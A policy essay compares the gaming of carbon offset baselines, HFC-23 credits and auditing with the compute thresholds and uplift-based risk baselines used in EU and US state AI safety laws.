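# How carbon accounting has been gamed, and what that warns about compute and benchmark thresholds for AI

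## How carbon is counted and how AI rules use thresholds

Carbon accounting is the practice of estimating how much greenhouse gas a country, company or project emits or keeps out of the air. Governments set climate targets in these numbers, companies advertise them, and traders buy and sell them. Since 2023, lawmakers have also begun to write counted quantities into rules for artificial intelligence. The main one is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model; test scores play a smaller part. Both fields rely on a proxy, a quantity that is easy to count and stands in for what a rule is meant to control. Regulators have some three decades of experience with carbon proxies that diverged from actual emissions but almost none with AI proxies, so the carbon record is worth searching for warnings.

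### Three kinds of carbon account

The common unit is the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent: the amount of any greenhouse gas that warms the planet as much as one tonne of carbon dioxide does, usually reckoned over a hundred years. Hardly anyone measures these tonnes directly. Some large power stations carry instruments in their chimneys, but most figures come from a multiplication:

emissions = activity × emission factor

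The activity might be litres of diesel burned or head of cattle kept. The emission factor is the amount assumed to be emitted per unit of that activity. A lorry fleet that burns a million litres of diesel, at about 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide per litre, is counted as emitting about 2,700 tonnes. The diesel factor is reliable because it follows from chemistry, but the factors for a cow, a rice paddy or a leaking gas well are much less certain.

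An inventory is an account of emissions over a period, normally a year. Countries compile national inventories under the United Nations climate convention, using methods from the UN's climate science panel. These inventories cover emissions from each country's own territory, and governments use them to set targets and check progress, including under the 2015 Paris Agreement.

A company inventory covers one firm's emissions, most often under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a private standard that two non-governmental bodies first published in 2001. Whoever compiles the inventory has to set its boundary by deciding which activities to count. The firm's own boilers and vehicles are included, but it is progressively harder to decide how to treat its purchased electricity, its suppliers and its customers' use of its products. Investors, customers and, increasingly, regulators read the result. Company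 inventories overlap because the emissions from a power company's fuel also appear in the inventories of firms that buy its electricity. Their sum therefore means little, whereas national inventories are designed to add up to something close to a world total.

Project credits rest on different arithmetic. Somebody protects a forest or hands out stoves that burn less wood, and receives offset credits, tradable certificates that each stand for one tonne avoided or removed. Roughly:

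credits = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage

The baseline is an estimate of what would have happened without the project, and leakage is any rise in emissions that the project causes elsewhere. Buyers count the credits against their own emissions, either voluntarily or to meet a legal obligation. An inspector can check an inventory against fuel bills or satellite readings, but cannot measure what would have happened without the project, because the project went ahead.

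### The AI thresholds

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. The European Union has set its threshold at 10^25 FLOPs, and three American states have set theirs at 10^26. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take almost 800 years to reach 10^25, while ten thousand of them would take about a month.

The first legal threshold of this kind came in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal. The EU's AI Act followed in 2024. It places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the current text, a model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities"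 or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers may contest this presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

The European Commission's *Recital 111*, which gives the lawmakers' reasons, defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The legal definition therefore changes as the most advanced models improve, but the numerical threshold stays fixed until someone amends it.

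The Commission's power to designate individual models can partly make up for that. The criteria are in Annex XIII to the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the first four: the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size or quality of the training data, training compute, and the kinds of input and output. The copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu continues with benchmarks (standardised tests for models) and other capability evaluations, the number of registered end-users, and reach, which the Commission presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access. The annex sets no pass mark, so a test score can inform the Commission's decision but does not trigger duties by itself. For models that run AI agents, the Commission advises that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

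The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). It can fine a provider just for refusing to answer an information request.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, uses two tests, training compute and revenue. The text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, must publish a transparency report on release and report critical safety incidents. A developer that, with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must write, publish and follow a framework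 for managing catastrophic risk. Legislative staff at the California State Assembly noted that the bill prescribes no particular standard for these disclosures. Developers must explain how, if at all, they handle the risk. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the purpose as generating evidence for later policy. On 18 November, the Governor's release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards.

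New York and Illinois copied both tests. New York's governor signed a first version in December 2025 and the negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 and became the first state to require independent audits of developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three statutes a de facto national standard, since the large developers operate in all three states.

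| Law | What is counted | What it triggers | Who can change the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP; for individual designation, also benchmarks, reach and other Annex XIII criteria | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | European Commission, by delegated act |
| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | Transparency and incident reports; for large developers, a published risk framework and summaries of risk assessments | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
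| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same two tests | Much as in California, with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement that large developers file with the state | Legislature, with recommendations from an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (from January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028) | Same two tests | Much as in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | Legislature, with recommendations from the state emergency management agency |

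The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act, although the European Parliament and the member states can object. In the three states, the statute sets the number, and only legislators can change it from 10^26. New York's new office may write rules to implement the law, and the agency that will administer the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* must report every year from 2029 with any updates it recommends. Officials in these states also cannot apply the law to a dangerous model below the threshold. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) contrasts this gap with the EU's power to designate.

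### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers worry about the harm that a capable model might do or help somebody to do, but nobody can measure that before the model exists. Compute is more practical to use in a rule because a developer must plan and pay for it in advance, so both the developer and the regulator can know early whether the rule will apply.

Training compute is also hard to hide, because a run near the frontier costs many millions of dollars and occupies specialised chips for weeks. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, add that a company renting out the chips might be able to confirm the amount used without seeing anything proprietary. The expense is also politically useful, because a high threshold spares universities, small firms and individual researchers. California's legislators wrote similar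 preferences into the instructions for future updates. The Department of Technology must aim for simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. These criteria favour compute over almost any direct test of capability.

Compute thresholds are useful only if compute is related to capability. The evidence for this comes from scaling laws, the measured relationships between the resources used in training and the errors a model makes. As compute rises, together with data and model size, prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives the example of arithmetic in GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI. Performance stayed close to zero in smaller versions and jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but the article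 responds that all-or-nothing outcomes, such as whether a car crashes, are often what matter. Either way, a FLOP count gives a rough idea of a model's overall capability but is a poor guide to which particular dangerous things it can do.

For this reason few advocates of compute thresholds treat them as a measure of risk. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* recommends using one as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. Erben and colleagues call compute the best proxy available before deployment, and would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models instead of tracking a fixed level of ability. By that standard, the current threshold of 10^25 looks slightly too low and the one of 10^26 slightly too high. Sexton, using counts from the research group Epoch AI, reports that at least 30 models had passed 10^25 by June 2025, and that only a handful were thought to have passed 10^26. Those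 counts are now well out of date, and whether to move either threshold is disputed.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once officials use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A proxy is useful only because it normally moves with the thing it stands for. When money or legal duties depend on the proxy, people have a reason to look for ways to change one without the other.

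Read strictly, the law covers only failures that the rule itself causes. Counts also go wrong for other reasons, so a regulator who treats every gap between count and harm as cheating will often choose the wrong remedy.

Gaming means changing what is counted, or how it is counted, so that the figure improves but the underlying harm does not. It can be legal. For example, a firm that sells its dirtiest plant but keeps buying the plant's output lowers its reported emissions, even though the plant emits as much as before. An AI developer would be gaming a compute threshold if it rearranged a training run so that part of the compute didn't count toward the legal total.

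People who make honest errors have no such motive. A ministry may use an emission factor that is too low for its country's coal because nobody has tested the coal, and a developer may misjudge how many operations its chips performed. Better measurement corrects these errors, but it costs money.

Drift occurs when a proxy stops tracking harm because technology has changed, without anyone intending it. An emission factor for grid electricity that was set when most of the power came from coal becomes less accurate as wind and solar farms open. Compute thresholds drift as algorithms improve and a given level of capability takes less compute to reach. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the compute budget about every nine months. At that pace, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP needs about 6 × 10^23 after three years, or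 four doublings. According to Erben and colleagues, thresholds also drift because developers now get much of their improvement from letting a model compute for longer while it answers, which weakens the tie between capability and the main training run. California's legislators anticipated some of this, warning in the findings at the start of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and call for further legislation.

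One can roughly separate gaming, error and drift by asking which would remain if the rule had never existed. Gaming would disappear, since nobody would have a reason for it. Error and drift would remain, but error is present from the first day, while drift grows with time. Real cases are often mixed. If ten accepted methods for estimating a baseline scatter evenly around the truth, and the seller of the credits may choose among them, the seller will tend to choose one that errs in the profitable direction. That choice is gaming, even though each method was developed in good faith. A favorable error also tends to last longer than an unfavorable one, because whoever benefits has little reason to look for it.

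### A quantity to reduce and a line that sorts

Carbon accounts measure emissions, which governments want to reduce. Each tonne does the same harm wherever it enters the air, so a false tonne does the same damage in any account, and the damage adds up. An inventory that misses 5% of emissions understates the harm by 5%. Almost every participant, whatever its emissions, can gain a little money from a small distortion.

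A compute threshold works differently because it only sorts models into covered and uncovered. A developer whose model took 5 × 10^26 operations gains nothing by cutting the count by a tenth. The developer would have to cut it by 80% to escape the California law and by 98% to escape the EU's presumption. So developers whose models are not far above a threshold should be the most tempted to game the count, and most measurement errors should be harmless. But the errors that do matter are serious, because adding up models' compute does not measure total harm, and a single dangerous model wrongly left uncovered could outweigh a hundred that the law sorted correctly.

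Emissions also measure harm more directly than compute does. A tonne of carbon dioxide that is actually emitted is very nearly the harm itself, whereas compute is a sign of capability, which is in turn a sign of risk. Greater efficiency therefore serves the purpose of climate policy but can weaken a compute threshold. A steelworks that makes the same steel with half the emissions has reduced the harm. A developer that reaches the same capability with half the compute may fall below the legal threshold with a model that is no less dangerous, perhaps without having considered the law at all.

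The contrast is imperfect because some carbon rules also use thresholds to decide who is covered. The EU's emissions trading system, for instance, includes combustion plants above 20 megawatts of heat input and leaves out most smaller ones. Such rules resemble a compute threshold more closely than offset credits or inventories do. The EU's compute threshold for AI is also less rigid than it looks, since a provider above it can argue for an exemption and the Commission can include a model below it. In the American states, the compute threshold applies automatically, and a second threshold of $500 million in revenue determines how much a developer above the first must do.

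## Offset credits and the baseline problem

Project credits have the worst record of the three kinds of carbon account, mostly because of problems with the baseline. A developer who overstates the baseline sells credits for reductions that never happened, and the buyer then uses those credits to justify real emissions.

### How a credit is made

A developer starts from a methodology, a rulebook that an international body or a private registry has approved for one type of project. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol led to two large international schemes, the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) for projects in developing countries and Joint Implementation for projects in countries with their own emission limits. Verra, based in Washington, runs the largest private registry.

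The developer forecasts the baseline using the methodology. An accredited auditing firm checks the plan, and the scheme registers the project. Once the project is running, the developer monitors actual emissions, for instance with satellite images of a forest or a meter on an incinerator, and estimates leakage, such as logging that has moved to the next valley. An auditor checks these figures too, and the scheme issues credits for the baseline minus actual emissions and leakage. The developer sells the credits, often through traders, and the last buyer cancels them in the registry and subtracts the same number of tonnes from its own emissions account.

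Suppose a forest of 100,000 hectares releases 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each hectare cleared. Without rangers, it would lose 300 hectares a year. Rangers paid from credit sales reduce the loss to 200, and the scheme deducts 10% for leakage. But the developer has forecast that the forest would lose 1,000 hectares a year without them.

| | True baseline, with rangers | Inflated baseline, with rangers | Inflated baseline, no rangers |
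|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline loss (hectares a year) | 300 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actual loss (hectares a year) | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| Claimed saving before leakage (tonnes) | 50,000 | 400,000 | 350,000 |
| Credits after leakage | 45,000 | 360,000 | 315,000 |
| Real reduction (tonnes) | 45,000 | 45,000 | 0 |

In the last column, nobody protects anything, but the developer still earns 315,000 credits a year from the inflated forecast. That is seven times the 45,000 credits that the rangers' work adds.

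Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, describe offsets as in principle "a zero-sum game for the atmosphere", because the project emits a tonne less and the buyer a tonne more. If the project's reduction is fictitious, total emissions rise. As a safeguard, Joint Implementation required the host country to cancel one of its own emission allowances for every credit it issued, so the host should have had to make up for a false credit with a real reduction. But about 95% of the credits came from countries whose limits were far above their actual emissions, and these countries could cancel spare allowances without reducing emissions. Kollmuss et al. judged that about three quarters of the scheme's 872 million credits were unlikely to represent additional reductions, and that global emissions may have been some 600 million tonnes higher as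 a result.

### How many credits were real

The broadest attempt to measure the shortfall is by Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*. They used a machine-learning tool to rank some 65,000 search results by likely relevance, screened the top of the list, and added further studies by hand. They kept only work with a credible comparison, such as similar land outside a project, households that received no stove, or a factory's own earlier records. Fourteen of the studies they kept covered 2,346 crediting projects. From these they worked out what they call the offset achievement ratio:

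ratio = A × (baseline − actual − leakage) ÷ credits issued

Here the baseline is the researchers' estimate instead of the developer's. A ranges from 0, for a project that would have gone ahead without the credits, to 1, for a project that depended entirely on them.

Less than 16% of the 972 million credits in the sample represented real emission reductions, so more than 800 million probably had no reduction behind them. The share varied widely between project types.

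| Project type | Credits backed by real reductions | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a refrigerant by-product | 68% | Factories' waste gas with and without crediting |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Forest loss in 48 projects and on similar land elsewhere |
| Destroying SF6, an industrial gas | 16% | Waste gas before and during crediting, and standard values |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Developers' assumptions in 51 projects with published research; one randomised trial |
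| Wind power in China | No significant effect | Financial viability of wind farms with and without credits |
| Improved forest management in the United States | No significant effect | Logging and carbon stocks in 106 projects and on similar land |

The sample covers about a fifth of all credits ever issued and includes only the project types that researchers chose to study, so 16% is not an estimate for the whole market. Most of the 2,346 projects are wind farms in China and India. For wind in China and for American forest management, Probst and colleagues counted "no significant effect" as a ratio of zero, which is harsher than the statistics strictly warrant. But they left out the risk that a protected forest later burns and the double counting of one reduction by two projects. Including either would lower the figure.

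The cookstove result also depends on how households use their stoves after the baseline is set. In a randomised trial of one Indian project, Aung and colleagues gave efficient stoves to 96 of 187 households. Firewood use did not fall significantly, and 40% of the recipients also kept using their old stoves. Most cookstove methodologies rely on occasional surveys, in which people may give the answer they think the surveyor wants. One Gold Standard methodology instead requires meters on the stove or fuel, and it had the lowest risk of over-crediting.

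### Forests and the choice of comparison

Forest protection projects, known as REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation), have drawn the most scrutiny. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six independent evaluations of 44 early projects, a little under half of those that had produced credits by 2020. Each evaluation replaced the developer's forecast with measurements made afterwards, comparing forest loss in the project area with loss on outside land that had faced similar pressures.

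Most of the 44 projects seem to have reduced deforestation. It was lower than on the comparison land in 36 of them, though the difference was statistically significant in only 12. But together the developers had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations support, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 26.5. The average per project was lower, at 4.1 times, because a few very large issuers account for much of the excess. Two projects in Madagascar and one in Peru avoided more deforestation than their developers had claimed.

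Part of the gap came from the reference area, whose past clearing supplies the baseline. The developer picks this land, which is supposed to resemble the project. Swinfield and colleagues were able to map the reference areas of 17 projects and found that they were generally easier to reach and less forested than the projects. For one project in Peru, the average travel time was 14 hours in the reference area and over 25 hours in the project. Loggers and farmers can reach such a reference area more easily, so its past clearing overstates the threat to the more remote project forest.

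To see how much each choice mattered, the researchers put the developers' inputs into their own calculation one at a time. By the independent method, the median project saved 0.18% of its forest a year. Using the developers' measurements inside the projects raised this only to 0.20%, and using their reference areas as well raised it to 0.64%. Correcting for the developers' satellite maps, which picked up less clearing, brought it back to 0.35%. The developers had claimed 0.95%. Swinfield and colleagues attribute the remaining difference, 78% of the whole gap, to the models that developers used to project past clearing into the future. This figure is a residual from 17 projects, so it is a rough guide at best, but it fits with their finding that, for most projects, a different approved methodology, or the same one with other settings, would have given a more credible baseline.

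Developers could therefore choose the land, the model and the rulebook, and they earned more from choices that set the baseline too high. The comparison cannot show what any one developer intended, but good-faith errors should have gone in both directions, and few of these baselines were too low.

Registries and developers dispute the evaluations. West and colleagues had found that only about a tenth of the forest credits from Verra, a registry, were real, a finding Verra calls discredited in *Beyond the Headlines*, its reply to critics. Others in the industry have argued that independent researchers use global forest maps, which miss clearing that a developer's custom maps would catch. Swinfield and colleagues tested this in 36 project areas and found the opposite. The global map showed a median forest loss of 0.26% a year, and the developers' maps showed 0.17%. They could not repeat the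 test in the reference areas because developers seldom publish the figures.

A better objection is that the evaluations disagree with one another. Probst and colleagues compared two sets of estimates for the same 26 projects and found a correlation of only 0.4, so an estimate for a single project deserves little weight. The averages are more reliable, with 10.5% of credits real in one set and 18.5% in the other. The evaluators may also have missed some way in which project land differs from other land, since they had to use travel time to the nearest healthcare as a proxy for the land's economic value. According to Swinfield and colleagues, one of the six evaluations included a check on this, and a hidden factor would need several times the influence of the strongest known one to overturn the result. However, the two syntheses are not fully independent, because West co-authored both and both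 draw on his evaluations.

### Projects that would have gone ahead anyway

A baseline can also fail completely when the project would have gone ahead without credits. Schemes try to exclude such projects by requiring additionality, which means that the reduction would not have happened without the money from credits. The developer usually has to argue that the project was unprofitable without them or faced some other barrier, and the scheme judges each application individually.

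*Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential* (Wara 2008) shows how applications for offset credits can be plausible individually but not together. By the end of 2007, 24 Chinese gas-fired power stations had applied for CDM credits, claiming that coal plants would have been built instead without the credits. Gas cost more than coal in China, so each application sounded plausible. But the 24 applications covered 17.6 gigawatts, and China planned to build only 18.4 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity between 2004 and 2009. If all the applicants were right, China would have built almost no gas-fired stations without the CDM. Yet the government was promoting gas to reduce pollution, and the coastal plants had already signed contracts to pay for gas from a new pipeline whether they used it or not.

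Developers in Ukraine earned about a quarter of all Joint Implementation credits by extracting coal from waste heaps that might otherwise catch fire. Kollmuss and colleagues found that almost all of these projects were registered in 2012, at least four years after the work had begun. Developers could not count on revenue from credits when they started, so it is unlikely to have prompted the work. The baselines were also implausible, since they implied that the projects together had produced around 30% of Ukraine's coal.

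Wind farms need a lot of capital upfront and earn most of their income from electricity, so small, fluctuating credit payments rarely determine whether anyone builds them. In India, Calel and colleagues found that investors had built wind farms without credits on sites that were less windy and further from the grid than those of some CDM projects. If the farms on worse sites were profitable without credits, the ones on better sites presumably would have been too.

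Adverse selection is a related failure, in which a scheme attracts those who would do well under its rules without changing anything. California's forest programme often uses the average carbon per hectare for a forest type and region as the baseline. Landowners cannot tamper with this number, but they know how their own land compares with it, and those already above it can collect credits without changing how they manage their land. A study of 90 projects by Stapp and colleagues, which Probst's team included in its analysis, found that enrolled land had been logged less than average for decades before it joined. Overall, the study found no significant evidence that the programme had changed how owners managed their forests. Adverse selection is harder to police than an inflated forecast because it can happen without anyone falsifying anything.

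### Paid to destroy a waste gas

Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for Teflon, produce between 1.5 and 4 tonnes of HFC-23 as waste for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. The Kyoto rules counted one tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Before the CDM, factories in developing countries released their HFC-23 into the air, though burning it costs little. Projects to destroy it were therefore very likely additional, and the dispute has been over how much gas there was to destroy.

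Wara worked out the economics for one kilogram of refrigerant, assuming 3% waste and a price of €10 a credit:

0.03 kg of HFC-23 × 11,700 = 351 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent = 0.351 credits

0.351 credits × €10 = €3.51

€3.51 − €0.09 for destruction = €3.42

The refrigerant sold for about €1.60 a kilogram. A factory could earn more than twice as much from destroying its waste as from selling the refrigerant, so it could profit from making refrigerant just to have waste to destroy.

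The CDM's board saw the danger and limited credits to existing factories with at least three years of production records from 2000 to 2004. It also had to decide how much waste per tonne of refrigerant to credit. DuPont, an American manufacturer whose own plant had got the rate down to 1.3%, wanted the board to credit only the world's best practice. Developers replied that their factories could not match it. The board, which then had data from only two plants, set a maximum of 3%. The nineteen plants that eventually took part reported an average of 2.99%. Their output had also grown by 50% over the baseline years, while analysts had predicted 33%. Wara calls this evidence circumstantial, since demand for refrigerant may also have risen.

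Later data gave stronger evidence of gaming. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that some plants produced significantly less HFC-23 during periods when the rules barred them from claiming credits. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA, 2010), a campaign group, pointed out that several plants made almost exactly as much refrigerant each year as the rules would credit. The World Bank, which had invested in these credits, defended the methodology, but the CDM's board suspended it in 2010, according to Carbon Market Watch (2011), which had campaigned for the change. The European Union later barred HFC-23 credits from its emissions trading system.

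Two chemical sites in Russia provided something close to an experiment in removing safeguards. Both made HCFC-22 and SF6, a gas used in electrical equipment. The Kyoto rules counted each tonne of SF6 as 23,900 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At first, two of the three projects at the sites followed CDM safeguards that limited how much waste they could claim for. In June 2011, while the HFC-23 scandal was in the news, they adopted new monitoring plans without the safeguards and backdated them to January 2010. Kollmuss and colleagues report that waste rose abruptly from the second quarter of 2011, to unprecedented levels at both sites. Most of the rise came from more waste per tonne of product, which is hard to explain by customer demand. They estimate that 28 to 33 million credits were excess, or 66 to 79% of those issued for the periods without safeguards. The SF6 claims also conflicted with Russia's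 national inventory. The projects claimed to prevent between 93 and 199 tonnes of SF6 emissions a year, but in the years before they began, Russia had never reported emitting more than 53 tonnes in a year.

Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, argue that critics of the CDM counted the false credits but overlooked the gas that factories destroyed without credit. The rules capped the amount a factory could claim for, so a growing factory might destroy gas above the cap and receive nothing for it. For twelve projects in China and Mexico, they find it likely that this uncredited destruction nearly equalled the false credits. Their result depends on scenarios for how much refrigerant the factories would have made without the CDM, which is another baseline that nobody can observe. It also does not extend to Russia, where the safeguards no longer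 applied.

Even if every credit had been sound, the buyers paid far too much. Wara cites an estimate that destroying all the HFC-23 from developing countries would have cost about $31 million a year, but the credits for it cost hundreds of millions of euros. He suggests using an international fund to pay for the factories' equipment, as governments already did for chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

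### Auditors and who pays them

Auditors had approved the Russian figures at every stage. The auditing firm DNV confirmed the original project documents, which stated that the sites already destroyed some of their HFC-23 before crediting began. Bureau Veritas then confirmed revised documents stating that the sites had destroyed none. According to Kollmuss and colleagues, Bureau Veritas also approved reports in which a plant burned more gas than it had generated.

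In both the Kyoto schemes and the private market, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Cynthia Giles, a former official of the US Environmental Protection Agency, argues in Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) that auditors may favor their clients without knowing it, and that rejecting a project can put an auditor out of business. Giles and the legal scholar Cary Coglianese examined 95 Verra projects that earlier research had found to be heavily over-credited. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports that 64% of Verra's active auditors had validated at least one of them. Drilled, a climate news outlet, gives the underlying numbers as 21 of 33 firms and 305 audits.

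Verra answers that clients pay for audits in practically every regulated industry, including finance and food safety. That is true, and the 64% does not prove that payment caused the failures, since a busy firm will eventually handle a bad project. But the figure does make it hard to blame a few careless auditors. Financial audits also differ because investors who rely on a company's accounts lose money if its profits turn out to be false, so they have a reason to press for strict audits. A company that buys an empty credit can still subtract a tonne from its reported emissions unless somebody exposes the credit.

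Supervision seems to matter as well. Host governments ran 97% of Joint Implementation under their own rules, which set no penalty for auditors who did poor work. Bureau Veritas audited projects that earned 78% of the credits. In a random sample of 60 projects, Kollmuss and colleagues found the additionality claim implausible in 77% of those that Bureau Veritas had approved at the outset, compared with 12% for all other auditors. The comparison is not quite fair, because the firm's share of the work grew towards the end, when many of the weakest projects arrived. Developers of weak projects may also have sought it out.

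Stricter auditing would have solved only part of the problem. Auditors mainly check that a developer has followed the methodology, so if the methodology permits an unrepresentative reference area, an honest auditor has little ground for rejecting it. Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, therefore doubt that better auditing can rescue the market.

### Taking the baseline out of the developer's hands

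Some repairs are fairly simple. Verra and the Gold Standard no longer accept wind farms in most countries, although the newer Global Carbon Council does. In industry, a regulator can replace the factory's own history with a fixed benchmark. Joint Implementation did this for nitric acid plants in most of Western Europe. Developers could claim credits only for cutting emissions below a benchmark based on European regulations, typically 1.4 to 2.5 kilograms of nitrous oxide per tonne of acid. Kollmuss and colleagues rated nitric acid projects the only one of the six largest project types with high integrity overall. Schneider proposed the same remedy for HFC-23. A fixed benchmark suits factories because one nitric acid plant is much like another, but forests differ too much for a single number to work.

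For forests, the main reform is to calculate the baseline for a whole jurisdiction, such as a country or province. Two newer sets of rules, Verra's VM0048 and ART TREES, use the jurisdiction's average deforestation rate over five or six years. Data providers with no direct financial stake in the number of credits do the analysis. The reform removes the hand-picked reference area, and Swinfield and colleagues regard it as a substantial improvement.

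They do not think it is enough, because the baseline is still a forecast based on the past. Elections, new roads, droughts and commodity prices all change how much forest people clear. In jurisdictions without any project, actual deforestation has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100%. These errors would roughly cancel out if jurisdictions joined at random, but a government that expects clearing to fall anyway has more reason to join than one that expects it to rise. This is the California problem on a larger scale. A government might also tolerate more clearing for a few years to raise its average. VM0048 also lets individual projects operate within a jurisdiction, with baselines from the kind of spatial modelling that had performed badly before.

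Swinfield and colleagues propose dropping the forecast. At the end of each period, the scheme would measure forest loss in the project and on matched land outside it, and issue credits for the difference. Developers already wait for monitoring before they receive credits, so payment would come no later. But they would carry more risk, because they could not know in advance how many credits a year's work would earn. Registries have begun to adopt this approach for tree planting and managed forests, but not yet for REDD+. Swinfield and colleagues suggest that one obstacle is the implications for existing projects. They also expect any sound method to produce far fewer credits, so prices would have to rise to cover the cost of protecting a forest.

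Others have given up on repairing offsets. *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025) reviews the evidence on offsets. Its press release, reposted on the blog MasterResource, states that offsets "have failed for 25 years" and that most should be phased out. The evidence on early forest projects is compatible with either view. It shows that many projects reduced deforestation, but by less than their credits claimed, and no one has yet tested the new forest rules over a full crediting period.

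## AI safety claims measured against a baseline

Compute thresholds have no direct counterpart to carbon offset credits. None of the four AI laws described earlier lets a developer buy credits against training compute, so a company that uses 2 × 10^26 operations cannot pay a rival to train a smaller model and deduct the difference. The count also doesn't need a baseline, because the developer adds up operations that its chips actually performed.

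Baselines enter later, when a developer judges how dangerous its model is and how much protection it needs. Developers often answer in terms of marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what already exists:

marginal risk = risk with the model − baseline risk

An offset developer calculates emission reductions by subtracting actual emissions from a baseline, so a baseline set too high exaggerates the reductions. AI developers also gain from a high baseline, because they subtract it from the actual risk to estimate how much risk a model adds. If dangerous help already seems to be available everywhere, a new model looks harmless even when it adds risk.

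### Uplift and the choice of comparison

The usual way to measure marginal risk is an uplift study. Researchers give the same task to two groups of people, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. Anthropic ran such trials with novices for its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by the independent evaluator METR.

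The result depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. Suppose novices take a test on planning dangerous laboratory work, and 34% of those with the new model pass. The developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that raises the pass rate by at least 10 percentage points.

| What the comparison group may use | Pass rate without the new model | Uplift from the new model | Stronger safeguards? |
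|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks, but no web or AI | 5% | 29 points | Yes |
| Web search | 12% | 22 points | Yes |
| Last year's best model | 30% | 4 points | No |

The model is the same in every row. The last comparison also allows danger to build up unnoticed. If five developers release models one after another, and each model raises the pass rate by four points over the previous one, the rate climbs from 30% to 50% without any single release coming near the 10-point limit.

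Last year's model may also be a misleading baseline if it has strong safeguards. If its filters block nearly all such requests from the public, a would-be attacker is little better off than someone with web search, and an unprotected new model would add close to 22 points. The relevant baseline is the help people can actually get, which may be much less than what existing models could give.

Even a few percentage points could matter a great deal. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research non-profit in London, summarises Luca Righetti's model of the risk from lone attackers. Righetti supposes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15%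 to 1.0%, equivalent to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median estimates, though with wide uncertainty. If deaths rose in proportion to uplift, which is a crude assumption, a four-point rise in the share of capable graduates would mean nearly 5,000 additional expected deaths a year.

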